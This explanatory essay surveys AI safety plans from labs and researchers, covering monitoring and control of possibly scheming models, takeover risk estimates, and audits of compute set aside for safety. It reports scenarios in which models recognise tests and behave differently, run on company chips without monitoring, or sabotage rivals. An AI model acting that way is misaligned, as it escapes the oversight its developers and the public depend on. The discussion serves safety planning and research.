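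- *Misuse*: a person uses an AI system to do harm that its developer doesn't want.
- *Misalignment*: the AI system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.
- *Mistakes*: the AI system causes harm without realising it. For example, it might overload a power line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- *Structural risks*: harm results from the interactions of many people, organisations and AI systems, and no single one is at fault.

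The abstract then narrows the focus to "technical approaches to misuse and misalignment". Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, to deal with most mistakes. Structural risks are harder for a single developer to address because each may need its own solution, including new norms or institutions.

A race between companies or countries to train more powerful models looks most like a structural risk, since each participant may be acting reasonably. Many arguments for compute caps are about stopping such a race. Those arguments fall outside the agenda's scope, though it doesn't reject them.

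For misuse, the researchers want to identify dangerous capabilities early and then keep attackers away from them through security, access restrictions and monitoring. For misalignment, they would first try to train an aligned model, partly by using AI systems to help people judge work that is too difficult to check alone. In case that fails, they would also treat the model as a possible insider threat and limit the harm it could do through monitoring and access controls.

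They base this plan on five assumptions about how AI will develop:

1. Developers will continue with today's approach, which improves models through more compute, more data and better algorithms.
2. AI capabilities will not stop at the human level.
3. Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, but it could be by 2030.
4. AI systems may speed up AI research, and their improvements may make them better still at research.
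5. Progress will be approximately continuous. A gradual increase in inputs such as compute and research effort will not produce a large, sudden jump in general capability.

Under the first assumption, research on current models is worth doing because later ones will resemble them. The third is a reason to favour methods that developers could quickly apply to their existing training process. Under the fifth, researchers can test a safeguard on today's model, find out where it fails and repair it before models become much more capable.

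Progress can be continuous and still fast, because research effort counts as an input. If thousands of AI systems start doing research, that input could grow a hundredfold in a few months. Capability might then rise very quickly in calendar time while still rising smoothly relative to the inputs. The fourth and fifth assumptions are therefore compatible, but if both hold, there is less time for the learning that makes the fifth one useful.

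### What the continuity assumption does

Ho and colleagues fitted a simple version of the assumption, a formula in which capability rises by the same amount whenever effective compute grows by the same factor. On their scale, doubling effective compute adds about 0.12, quadrupling it about 0.23 and increasing it sixfold about 0.30. If the formula holds, each of the old testing intervals covers between a ninth and a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a developer would know roughly what to expect from the next model.

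In the Google DeepMind agenda, compute is only one of the inputs for forecasting how much more capable the next model will be, and no rule depends on how much compute a developer uses. Under the agenda, a developer that doubled its compute would not need to stop, but it should check that its safeguards still work at a slightly higher level of capability.

Smooth growth in general capability can still produce a sudden danger. If a cyberattack requires 30 successful steps in a row, a model that completes each step 85 per cent of the time will finish the attack less than 1 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent a step, it will finish about 21 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent about 74 per cent. A test that counted only completed attacks would show almost nothing and then a serious threat. Developers can reduce this problem by testing the individual steps. Anthropic attempted this in its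 original autonomy tests, which used simpler tasks that a model would have to master before it could survive on its own.

A larger failure of the assumption would affect several parts of the plan. A model might cross a dangerous threshold between two tests, before the developer had prepared safeguards. Experience with earlier models would be a poor guide, because the new model might fail in ways they never did. The second line of defence would also weaken, because it relies on monitors, often older AI models, that might not understand what the new model is doing. Researchers could no longer rely on discovering these problems while they were still small.

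A compute cap would not need the assumption in the same way, because it applies before the model exists. But whoever sets the cap would still have to guess how much compute makes a model dangerous, and might set the cap too high if capability can jump without warning.

The evidence for continuity is mixed. Ho and colleagues' formula describes an average over many tests, which can hide a sudden rise in one ability. Anthropic thought in 2024 that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly. By August 2026, its *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". It also warned that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves differently during tests, its scores might rise smoothly while its real abilities or intentions change abruptly.

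### The same assumption at OpenAI and Anthropic

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. In that case, developers would have to prepare by treating weaker systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it delayed the full release of GPT-2. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, the best way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

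In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that this approach has big advantages but worried that it would be most likely to fail in the most dangerous situations, "where something discontinuous happens". His objection also applies to Google DeepMind's plan. Learning from deployment prepares a company for problems similar to those it has already seen.

*Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that Anthropic originally expected the compute for the largest training runs to grow about a thousandfold over five years, or about fourfold a year. If scaling laws continued to hold, capability would rise by more than it had between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Anthropic used this forecast to argue that safety research was urgent and that researchers needed to work with the most advanced models, but it did not propose preventing the increase in compute.

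Anthropic was less confident than Google DeepMind that technical work would succeed. Its plan covered optimistic scenarios, where present methods are nearly enough, and pessimistic ones, where nobody can make very powerful AI safe. In the pessimistic case, Anthropic saw its role as providing evidence of the danger and warning the world, so that institutions could together prevent anyone from building such systems. That could require something like a compute cap, but Anthropic did not describe one.

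In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gives a more detailed list of what Anthropic or a similar developer would have to achieve for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. He treats compute mainly as something the company needs. He argues that a developer must stay near the frontier to do useful safety work, and that one that fails to get enough compute could lose most of its chance to contribute. A compute limit on Anthropic alone would therefore undermine his plan, but a limit on every developer would not necessarily do so.

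### What the agendas leave to governments

These documents differ on who is responsible for governance. Google DeepMind's agenda concentrates on technical approaches and excludes governance. OpenAI describes safety as a shared effort that involves governments and other companies, but devotes most of its account to its own methods. *Core Views on AI Safety* leaves the hardest case, in which alignment fails, to the world's institutions. Bowman's checklist has no tasks for the period after transformative AI arrives, because he hopes that governments and other organisations will by then have taken over the major decisions.

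All three safety frameworks now depend partly on what other developers do, which earlier versions covered less. Google DeepMind wrote in the latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its safeguards would effectively reduce risks to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective.

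Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, the policy recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case that its models don't have dangerous goals and that nobody can use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the industry-wide standards alone. It thinks the best way to apply them is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make this case and whether it is good enough. The policy doesn't say whether those third parties should use a compute threshold to choose the developers, although Anthropic's proposed law would use one.

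Anthropic's roadmap does include governance. The company's policy lists the roadmap's scope as "Security, Alignment, Safeguards, and Policy". Anthropic describes its goals in these areas as public targets that it will grade itself against, not hard commitments. The 2026 goals include ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble.

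In February 2026, Anthropic's safety roadmap set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for building an internal method of finding ways around the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The method had to match what the participants in its bug bounty programme could find together. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that had run from April to September, and completed the goal on 6 October.

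Anthropic set a calendar date for that deadline. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it would have grown about tenfold between Anthropic's announcement of the goal and the deadline. The 2023 policy required new tests after a fourfold increase. A roadmap with fixed dates works if developers can predict how capable their models will be when each safeguard is ready. If AI research speeds up, safeguards finished on schedule may still come too late.

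## Researchers' plans for the case that powerful AI arrives soon

Several alignment researchers have written plans for what to do if AI can do most of a lab's research within a few years. The plans differ mainly in whether they rely on governments, one careful company, or a few worried employees to act.

### Hobbhahn's plan for 2027

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In early 2025 he asked what a company should do if it expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of three months at most. His median forecast was that AI would be able to replace a top researcher at a leading laboratory in 2027, and that laboratories would run between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028. He thought a plan was needed even if the chance of this was only 10 per cent.

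He chose pessimistic assumptions: nobody would agree to stop racing, governments would sign no major treaty, and alignment research would produce no breakthrough, only better versions of existing tools. The company then had to, at a minimum, protect its model weights and methods from theft and make sure that the first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, was not successfully *scheming* (secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate). With such an AI, the company might do a century's worth of human safety research in under a year and use the results to make its next model safe.

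Hobbhahn put these tasks first:

- Keep building models that reason in text people can read, provided the text reflects the real reasons for what the model does.
- Monitor that reasoning, and the model's actions, in detail.
- If the reasoning becomes unreadable, rely mainly on control measures designed for a model that is scheming.
- Study how scheming develops, and build tests that show whether the monitoring and control work.
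- Start early on security, because some measures take years to build.

Research into the fundamentals of alignment came second. He wanted it to continue, but thought it was too risky to depend on with only two or three years left.

Compute played a minor role in Hobbhahn's plan, which proposed no limit on it. He accepted that a hardware shortage might slow AI systems' self-improvement, but thought better software could probably keep it going. He wanted security that would stop an employee from secretly retraining a model on the company's chips. He thought that once AI did most of the research, a company might dismiss its least trustworthy staff and give the others more compute.

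Hobbhahn also wanted companies to keep models' reasoning readable, even if it costs up to twice as much to run them in ordinary use and up to five times as much where the stakes are high. With a fixed number of chips, a model that costs twice as much to run can serve only half as many customers or do half as much research. He noted that a company that won't pause for more than three months may not accept that cost either.

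A reader objected in the comments on Hobbhahn's post that he had left out most of the work that could get governments involved. A plan for the same timeline that relied mainly on government would include demonstrations of dangerous abilities for officials, emergency preparations, and ways to verify compliance with domestic or international rules. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see someone write it.

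### Greenblatt's plans by level of political will

Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which develops control methods. His timeline was longer than Hobbhahn's. In a February 2025 interview, *The 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, he estimated a 25 per cent chance that AI would automate AI research within four years and a 50 per cent chance that it would do so within eight.

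That October, Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted possible responses by how much political will they need:

- *Plan A*: countries reach a strong international agreement, which gives about ten years for safety work while AI advances slowly.
- *Plan B*: the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety.
- *Plan C*: the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety, then quickly hands the work over to AI systems, even if the handover is rough.
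- *Plan D*: the institutions around them show little interest, and a small team inside a company uses a limited amount of compute to get safety research out of AI and prepare a handover that is plausibly safe.
- *Plan E*: almost nobody is working on the problem, so the main task is to create political will.

Greenblatt's personal estimates of the risk that AI systems take over were 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt ranked second among 413 entries in forecasting AI progress during 2025. That is a good reason to trust Greenblatt's sense of short-term trends, but nobody can check a takeover forecast in the same way.

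Plan A has the lowest risk, but Greenblatt concluded that people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D. The argument depends on how likely each situation is. Suppose, for illustration, that Plan A has a 5 per cent chance of happening and Plan D a 40 per cent chance, and that the risk of takeover is 7 per cent under Plan A and 40 per cent under Plan D. Halving the risk under Plan A would lower the total risk by 0.05 × 3.5, or less than 0.2 percentage points. Halving it under Plan D would lower the total by 0.4 × 20, or 8 points.

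Moving the world from one plan to another could also reduce risk substantially. Each percentage point of probability that shifts from Plan E to Plan A lowers the total risk by 0.68 percentage points, so a shift of 12 points would match the gain within Plan D. Whether to work on a company's methods or on governments therefore depends heavily on how much anyone can influence governments.

### Plan A as a system for controlling chips

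Greenblatt has worked on both. Mowshowitz names him among the people behind *AI 2040*, a detailed version of Plan A that AI Futures Project published in 2026. *AI 2040* describes what its writers think should happen. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments intervene and delay it until 2040.

Compute is central to Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, chips would go only to licensed customers, and auditors and inspectors would check how those customers use them. The article gives an estimate that officials could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

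In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the head of the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies and other countries would verify what those companies were doing, with no global regulator like the one OpenAI proposed in 2023.

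If manufacturers have delivered about 15 million H100-equivalents, the untraced 1.5 per cent amounts to 225,000. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second each, these could complete a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known run, in about two months. But a secret project would first have to gather the chips from many owners, then house and power them without anyone noticing.

Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is convincing if the open projects are moving at full speed, but Plan A is meant to slow them. A covert project could therefore have years to overtake them, and better algorithms would let it do more with its hidden chips.

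Kokotajlo's plan also includes measures in case the agreement collapses. One, described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is to destroy the compute built after the deal, which would prevent a compute overhang from chips that countries had stockpiled during the agreement. A country that has just walked out has little reason to destroy its own chips, so the measure would have to work without its cooperation.

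### A company with a six-month lead

A supplement to *AI 2040* covers a world where governments do much less. Greenblatt and a co-author wrote it as rough notes, which another writer reorganised as *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*. Under Plan C, which the supplement follows, a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. Its leaders want to win, but they will slow down for several months to reduce the risk of a takeover.

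Take a company with a lead of six months. Under the roadmap, it would go through four phases:

1. *Preparation* lasts until AI triples the pace at which the company's staff can do AI research. Models are still too weak to pose an existential risk directly, or to transform safety research.
2. *Mitigation* begins when models are capable enough for scheming to be a serious concern, and useful enough to speed up safety work. The company keeps making them more capable while it protects itself against them.
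3. *The pause* begins at a capability threshold. Models are now generally able to automate both AI research and the safety research that must accompany it, but the company does not yet know whether it can trust them. It stops making them more capable overall and works on their alignment and on their skill at safety research.
4. *After the handover*, AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, and make the strategic decisions.

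The company has to choose when to use its lead. Suppose that AI makes safety research three times as fast at the start of the second phase and ten times as fast at the threshold for the pause. The company wants to keep one month of its lead for the period after the handover, which leaves five months for the pause. Those five months would produce 15 months' worth of ordinary research if the company paused at the start of the second phase, and 50 months' worth if it waited for the threshold. Waiting doesn't shorten the lead as long as rivals advance at the same speed. A company that paused early would also have to advance to the threshold afterwards with only one month of its lead left.

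The case for waiting depends on the company being able to keep its models under control until the threshold. If it can't, it may do better to pause earlier. The roadmap still argues that a company with a short lead would usually do better to accept some loss-of-control risk in return for more time at the threshold. A company with a much longer lead could pause at both points.

If poor security lets Chinese laboratories progress mainly by copying leaked American models and methods, an American slowdown slows them too. The leading American company could then slow to the speed China would reach on its own and have more time while losing almost none of its lead, as long as other American companies slowed down as well.

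Even 50 months' worth of research may be far too little. If human researchers would need 25 years to make the next generation safe, the company would have done a sixth of the work. To finish in five months, it would need AI to make safety research 60 times faster. Hobbhahn's hope of fitting a century of research into less than a year would require a speedup of more than 100 times.

A smarter model might not close the gap. The roadmap predicts that human understanding will become the limit, because the company would have to hold its AI back until people had checked the work. This is also the main argument for an early handover, since AI systems that don't wait for people can get far more done before rivals catch up. But errors or bad intentions would then be much harder to catch.

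Greenblatt discusses this trade-off in *How do we more safely defer to AIs*. He argues that control stops being feasible once AI is capable enough, so people will eventually have to rely on systems they trust. The safest time to hand over to them would be when AI is only slightly more capable than the handover requires. The systems would have to be free of scheming and good at the work, including gaining more time.

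After a handover, the company's own compute becomes a danger. In the 2025 interview, Greenblatt described AI systems working so fast that they could use some of the company's chips without anyone monitoring them. If a company with 100,000 chips lost track of 1 per cent of them, those 1,000 chips could run 125 copies of a model that needs eight chips per copy.

The final month of the lead must also be enough for the AI systems to prevent a rival from building something worse. The roadmap lists four possible ways to do this: sharing an alignment method with low enough overhead for rivals to adopt, staying ahead of all rivals, getting governments to restrict them, or sabotaging them. It says that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover" and recommends the plan only for companies that have no more time to spend.

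### Being overtaken, or buying more time

The company could instead stop making its models more capable and let its rivals pass it. It could then put all its resources into safety, offer the results to the new leader, and show governments that it meant its warnings. The roadmap calls this self-immolation and says it may turn out to have been the morally right choice, but that chief executives are very unlikely to make it. One argument against it is that the new leader might not use the methods it was offered, though the roadmap warns that a company has an obvious motive to believe this.

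Josh Clymer, who has also worked at Redwood Research, considered a similar choice in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), which follows an imaginary responsible developer. The developer scales up quickly until AI meaningfully accelerates its research, and until then spends most of its safety effort on preparation. Its possible goals are to replace its human researchers with trustworthy AI, help bring about a long coordinated pause, or give up its position.

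A third way to avoid a handover is to make people more capable, most plausibly by simulating a human brain on a computer. The roadmap's very low-confidence guess is that this would take three to five years after fairly powerful AI exists and cost perhaps trillions of dollars. It calls the approach almost hopeless for a company with six months.

It might be more realistic for the company to use its AI to buy time from others. Much of this work concerns compute:

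- designing features built into chips that would let countries check or limit their use
- developing better ways to prove what a set of chips has computed
- letting AI inspect a rival's data centre and report only whether it complies with an agreement, so that no secrets leave the building
- searching for covert projects

Together these would supply most of the tools Plan A needs. The company can't impose an agreement, but it can make one easier to verify. It could also demonstrate dangerous capabilities to officials, which might make them more willing to sign. The roadmap also includes weapons research, partly to let a country threaten rival data centres. Its authors admit this is dangerous, particularly if the AI systems gained control of the weapons.

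### Carlsmith's three abilities

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written a series of essays on how people might solve the alignment problem. The essays describe what any schedule for solving it has to accomplish, rather than setting one out. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, his first goal is to avoid an AI takeover that is flagrantly contrary to human intentions and interests. This goal is more modest than the standard he had absorbed from earlier writers and now rejects, which was to build AI that people would gladly give almost unlimited power. People could achieve his goal by handling the problem (building superintelligent agents safely) or by avoiding it (not building them).

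Another of his essays names three abilities that a society needs: making more capable AI safe (*safety progress*), telling how dangerous the next step would be (*risk evaluation*), and holding back when that step is too dangerous (*capability restraint*). When one is weak, the others matter more. For example, a developer can manage with slow safety research if it can stop whenever it likes, but otherwise it has to finish the research on time.

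Carlsmith's essays don't depend on a particular date. The restraint they discuss could come from a single company or from a treaty, and it could be a compute cap or a pause that begins when a model reaches a certain level of ability, as in the Plan C roadmap. In Carlsmith's terms, Hobbhahn's plan allows three months of restraint and relies almost entirely on safety progress. Greenblatt's plans range from ten years of restraint to almost none.

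### Whether compute limits depend on political will

| Plan | Assumed timeline | Who acts | Part for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040* (Plan A) | Superintelligence in 2030 unless governments act | The United States and China, then other countries | Licensed chips, inspections, destruction of newer chips if the deal fails |
| Roadmap for Plan C | No date; the first phase is already under way and ends when AI triples the pace of research | One company with a lead of 1–12 months | Research on verifying chip use; chips freed for safety work during a pause |
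| Hobbhahn | AI replaces a top researcher in 2027 | A company that accepts a delay of up to 3 months | Higher running costs for readable reasoning; guarding the company's own chips |
| Greenblatt's Plan D | Even odds of automated AI research by 2033 | A small team inside a company | A limited budget for the team |

These plans include limits on other people's compute when they assume governments are willing to act, but not when they are written for a single laboratory. Short timelines don't explain the difference. *AI 2040* has superintelligence arriving in 2030 without a deal, only three years after Hobbhahn's date for AI replacing a top researcher, and it relies on chips more than any of the other plans. The reader who wanted a government-led version of Hobbhahn's plan also kept its timeline and added verification. A dispute over whether chip limits work doesn't explain the difference either,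 since Greenblatt contributed to both Plan A and the company roadmap.

The four plans provide less evidence than four independent plans would, because these researchers share many assumptions. Hobbhahn thanks Greenblatt and Clymer for their comments, and Carlsmith thanks Greenblatt. Part of the pattern also follows from the definitions. Greenblatt ranked his plans by political will, an international agreement needs something that inspectors can count, and a laboratory has no authority over anyone else's chips.

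Plan B would be a better test, because one government acts without its rivals' agreement. It could restrict chip exports to protect a lead of one to three years, as American developers already ask, without limiting the leading company's compute. The roadmap for Plan C also applies to a US government that would regulate its companies as strictly as it could without losing to China. Such a government could require testing or a pause, but a strict compute cap on American companies would use up the lead it wanted to keep. Political will within one country therefore supports limits on rivals sooner than limits on its own developers, and Plan A needs both kinds of limit.

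## The share of compute given to safety research

In Greenblatt's Plan D, a small team inside a company has to use AI to do useful safety research with whatever compute the company allows. The chips the team needs could otherwise train a stronger model or serve paying customers. Several researchers and companies have therefore proposed fixing the share of compute for safety in advance. OpenAI made the best-known such promise in 2023, but its safety team reportedly never received the compute.

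### Why safety research needs compute

To test whether a change in training makes models more honest, a researcher has to train some models with the change and some without it. Small models take little compute to train, but they may lack the abilities that would make a dishonest model dangerous. If the researcher trains each model with a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP used in the worked example, and trains each version three times to check that the result isn't due to chance, the six runs use 6×10^25 FLOP, or 60 per cent as much as the full run. OpenAI planned similar experiments in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), in which it would deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods could detect them.

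Monitoring uses compute for as long as a model runs, because another model usually has to read what it does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about a fifth to the compute used for the work it covers, which is the company's riskiest. Monitoring therefore takes about 17 per cent of the combined total. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra compute.

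Automated researchers could use far more compute. In 2023, OpenAI aimed to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then to scale up the work with "vast amounts of compute", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment*. If each copy of a model needs eight chips, a safety team with 5 per cent of a 25,000-chip cluster could run 156 copies, and a team with 20 per cent could run 625. As AI takes over research, the share of chips given to safety becomes close to the share of researchers working on it.

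### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. The team was to be led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's alignment work, and aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people within four years. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

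The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in the middle of May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its work into other research groups. On 17 May Leike explained his resignation on X, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He did not say how much of the promised compute the team had received.

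Four days later, Fortune (2024) cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI had never allocated the 20 per cent. They said the team had received much less, through the company's ordinary compute budget, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. The sources were anonymous, but their account fits what Leike had written under his own name.

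Altman replied on X that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Brockman then published a longer defence of the company's safety record, which did not address the 20 per cent promise. When US senators asked about the promise that summer, OpenAI replied that it had always covered safety work across the company, not one team.

The 2023 announcement partly supports this reply, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI introduced the new team and the 20 per cent in the same sentence, as parts of one effort. If OpenAI meant the whole company, Fortune's sources could be right about the team and OpenAI could still have kept its promise through other teams. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI gave no figures for the compute those teams used.

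### What 20 per cent could have meant

The words "secured to date" limit OpenAI's promise to a share of the compute it had in July 2023. If it had 100 units then, it promised 20, however many it bought later. The table shows how quickly those 20 units shrink as a share of the whole. One column assumes that the fleet of chips grows 2.5-fold a year. The other assumes threefold growth, because *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows at that rate. The compute itself probably grows faster than the spending, because chips' performance per dollar improves.

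| Years after the promise | Fleet at 2.5× a year | Share for safety | Fleet at 3× a year | Share for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 100 | 20% |
| 1 | 250 | 8% | 300 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 625 | 3.2% | 900 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 3,906 | 0.5% | 8,100 | 0.2% |

The promise can also be read as smaller or larger. If OpenAI meant to use up the 20 units over four years, safety research would get 5 units a year, or 0.8 per cent of the 625 units OpenAI would have after two years. "Secured" might instead include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If its contracts would have brought the fleet to 400 units, the promise was for 80, or 12.8 per cent of the total after two years. Many people understood the promise as 20 per cent of all the compute OpenAI would ever have, which would be 125 units after two years, 25 times as much as in the smallest reading. One of Fortune's sources said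 the team never learned how OpenAI intended to calculate the amount.

### Other proposals, and what companies disclose

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This amount would grow as a company's research budget grew, which avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's promise. But research budgets also cover salaries, so a company could reach a third by hiring safety researchers and still leave them short of chips.

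In August 2026, AI Futures Project suggested requiring companies to devote at least 25 per cent of their compute to safety. Companies could meet part of the minimum by donating compute to outside safety organisations. AI Futures Project also suggested that the government start with a trial at between 5 and 20 per cent, because nobody has yet worked out the details of enforcing such a rule.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, does not propose a specific share of compute for safety research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government first decide at what point automated AI research becomes seriously risky. Past that point, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure whether slowing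 AI would do more good than harm, so they prefer preparations that have little downside if the danger never appears.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a figure for safety's share of its research compute. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that safety took about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. For research that AI carried out, the share was 12 per cent. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it had counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. It also said that compute is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For the same reason, such a figure would not fully reflect Anthropic's later transfer of technical staff to safety.

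The 6 per cent is a share of research compute, so safety research's share of all Anthropic's compute must be lower, because the company also uses chips to serve customers. The figure also covers a single week chosen by the company, which is weak evidence about a whole year. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to let independent evaluators track such figures from inside the company. Anthropic expects its own numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

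OpenAI's 20 per cent for monitoring can't be compared with this figure. It measures the compute used to monitor certain work, so it would stay the same if OpenAI did no safety research. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a figure of either kind.

### Dean and Larsen's proposal

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, has the most detailed plan for making such figures trustworthy and then using them to slow AI down. It proposes a maximum on compute for research that makes AI more capable, rather than a minimum for safety.

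A company would begin by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the data and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For jobs that serve customers, it would include the model, the amount of text processed, whether the company later trains on the results, and the transcripts, unless an agreement with the customer forbids keeping them.

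The company would then convert all its chips to a common unit, such as the H100, and sort the jobs using AI and human reviewers. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The company would separately estimate how much compute sat idle, for example in new racks not yet switched on.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented disclosures, one for a company at full speed and one for a company that has shifted compute away from capabilities:

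| Use of compute | Full speed | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results reused for training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They count the customer traffic that feeds training as capabilities work, which brings the capabilities total to 66 per cent before the shift and 20 per cent after it. Before the shift, other research takes 4 of the 68 units that go to research, or 6 per cent, the same as Anthropic's disclosed share. After the shift it takes 11 of 30, or 37 per cent, slightly more than Bengio and colleagues asked for. Safety research gains a lot under this plan even though the plan sets no minimum for it, because the compute taken from capabilities has to be used for something else.

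The company would publish these shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classed as harmless, drawn in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute classed as harmless had gone to disguised capabilities research, the chance that the sample included at least one disguised project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or 96 per cent. If only 2 per cent had, the chance would be 45 per cent. Somebody would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

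Dean and Larsen want misreporting to carry a penalty. They suggest that companies first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in their financial reports, where a false statement would carry more liability. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers themselves. Competitors may also find it easier to slow down if they can trust a company that says it is slowing down.

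### How much a cap would slow research

According to the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, by about a year. The writers call this estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Cutting capabilities research from 66 per cent of compute to 15 per cent divides it by 4.4. You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year, and at that rate 4.4-fold growth takes 12 × ln 4.4 ÷ ln 4, or about 13 months. Under the cap, the company would have the research compute it would otherwise have had 13 months earlier. With the threefold growth of OpenAI's spending, the lag is about 16 months. The lag would not widen with time, because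 under a fixed percentage research compute would grow as fast as before.

The effect could be smaller if good ideas don't need much compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used by Meta and DeepSeek, and concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. A company with 15 per cent of a huge fleet could still run many small experiments. However, the compute needed for the compute-heavy innovations in the catalogue has doubled each year, so a cap would hold back that work more.

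A year's delay is also longer than the American lead over China, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts at six to seven months. The article argues that the United States would still probably keep some of its lead, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without them. Diminishing returns also mean that giving up a large share of compute sets a developer back less than it seems.

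Dean and Larsen think a year most likely would not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up a more durable regime, such as Plan A or the international agreement that MIRI proposes.

### How a company could cheat

Dean and Larsen also argue that basic logging and auditing would not be enough to verify a slowdown. Companies that publish their shares voluntarily have little reason to cheat, but a cap would give them a strong incentive to do so. Their diagram of the system marks seven attack points, most of them at the logging stage, where a company could leave jobs out of the records or enter them incorrectly.

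They worry most about two others, because a company could drift into them without anyone deciding to lie:

- *External compute*: a company pays an outside firm to do capabilities work on its own chips. The AI Futures Project gave an example in August, in which the outside firm generates training data and sends it back. It suggested that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.
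- *Misclassification*: a company puts capabilities research in another category. Staff who want their project to continue will tend to find reasons why it counts as safety.

Executives could also deceive the auditor outright, and groups of employees could deceive the executives.

Auditing is also harder when the company isn't allowed to keep a customer's transcripts. The auditor can count the text the model processed for that customer but can't read it, so the auditor can't easily tell a real customer from a research team using a customer's account. Dean and Larsen treat how to classify this traffic as a separate question.

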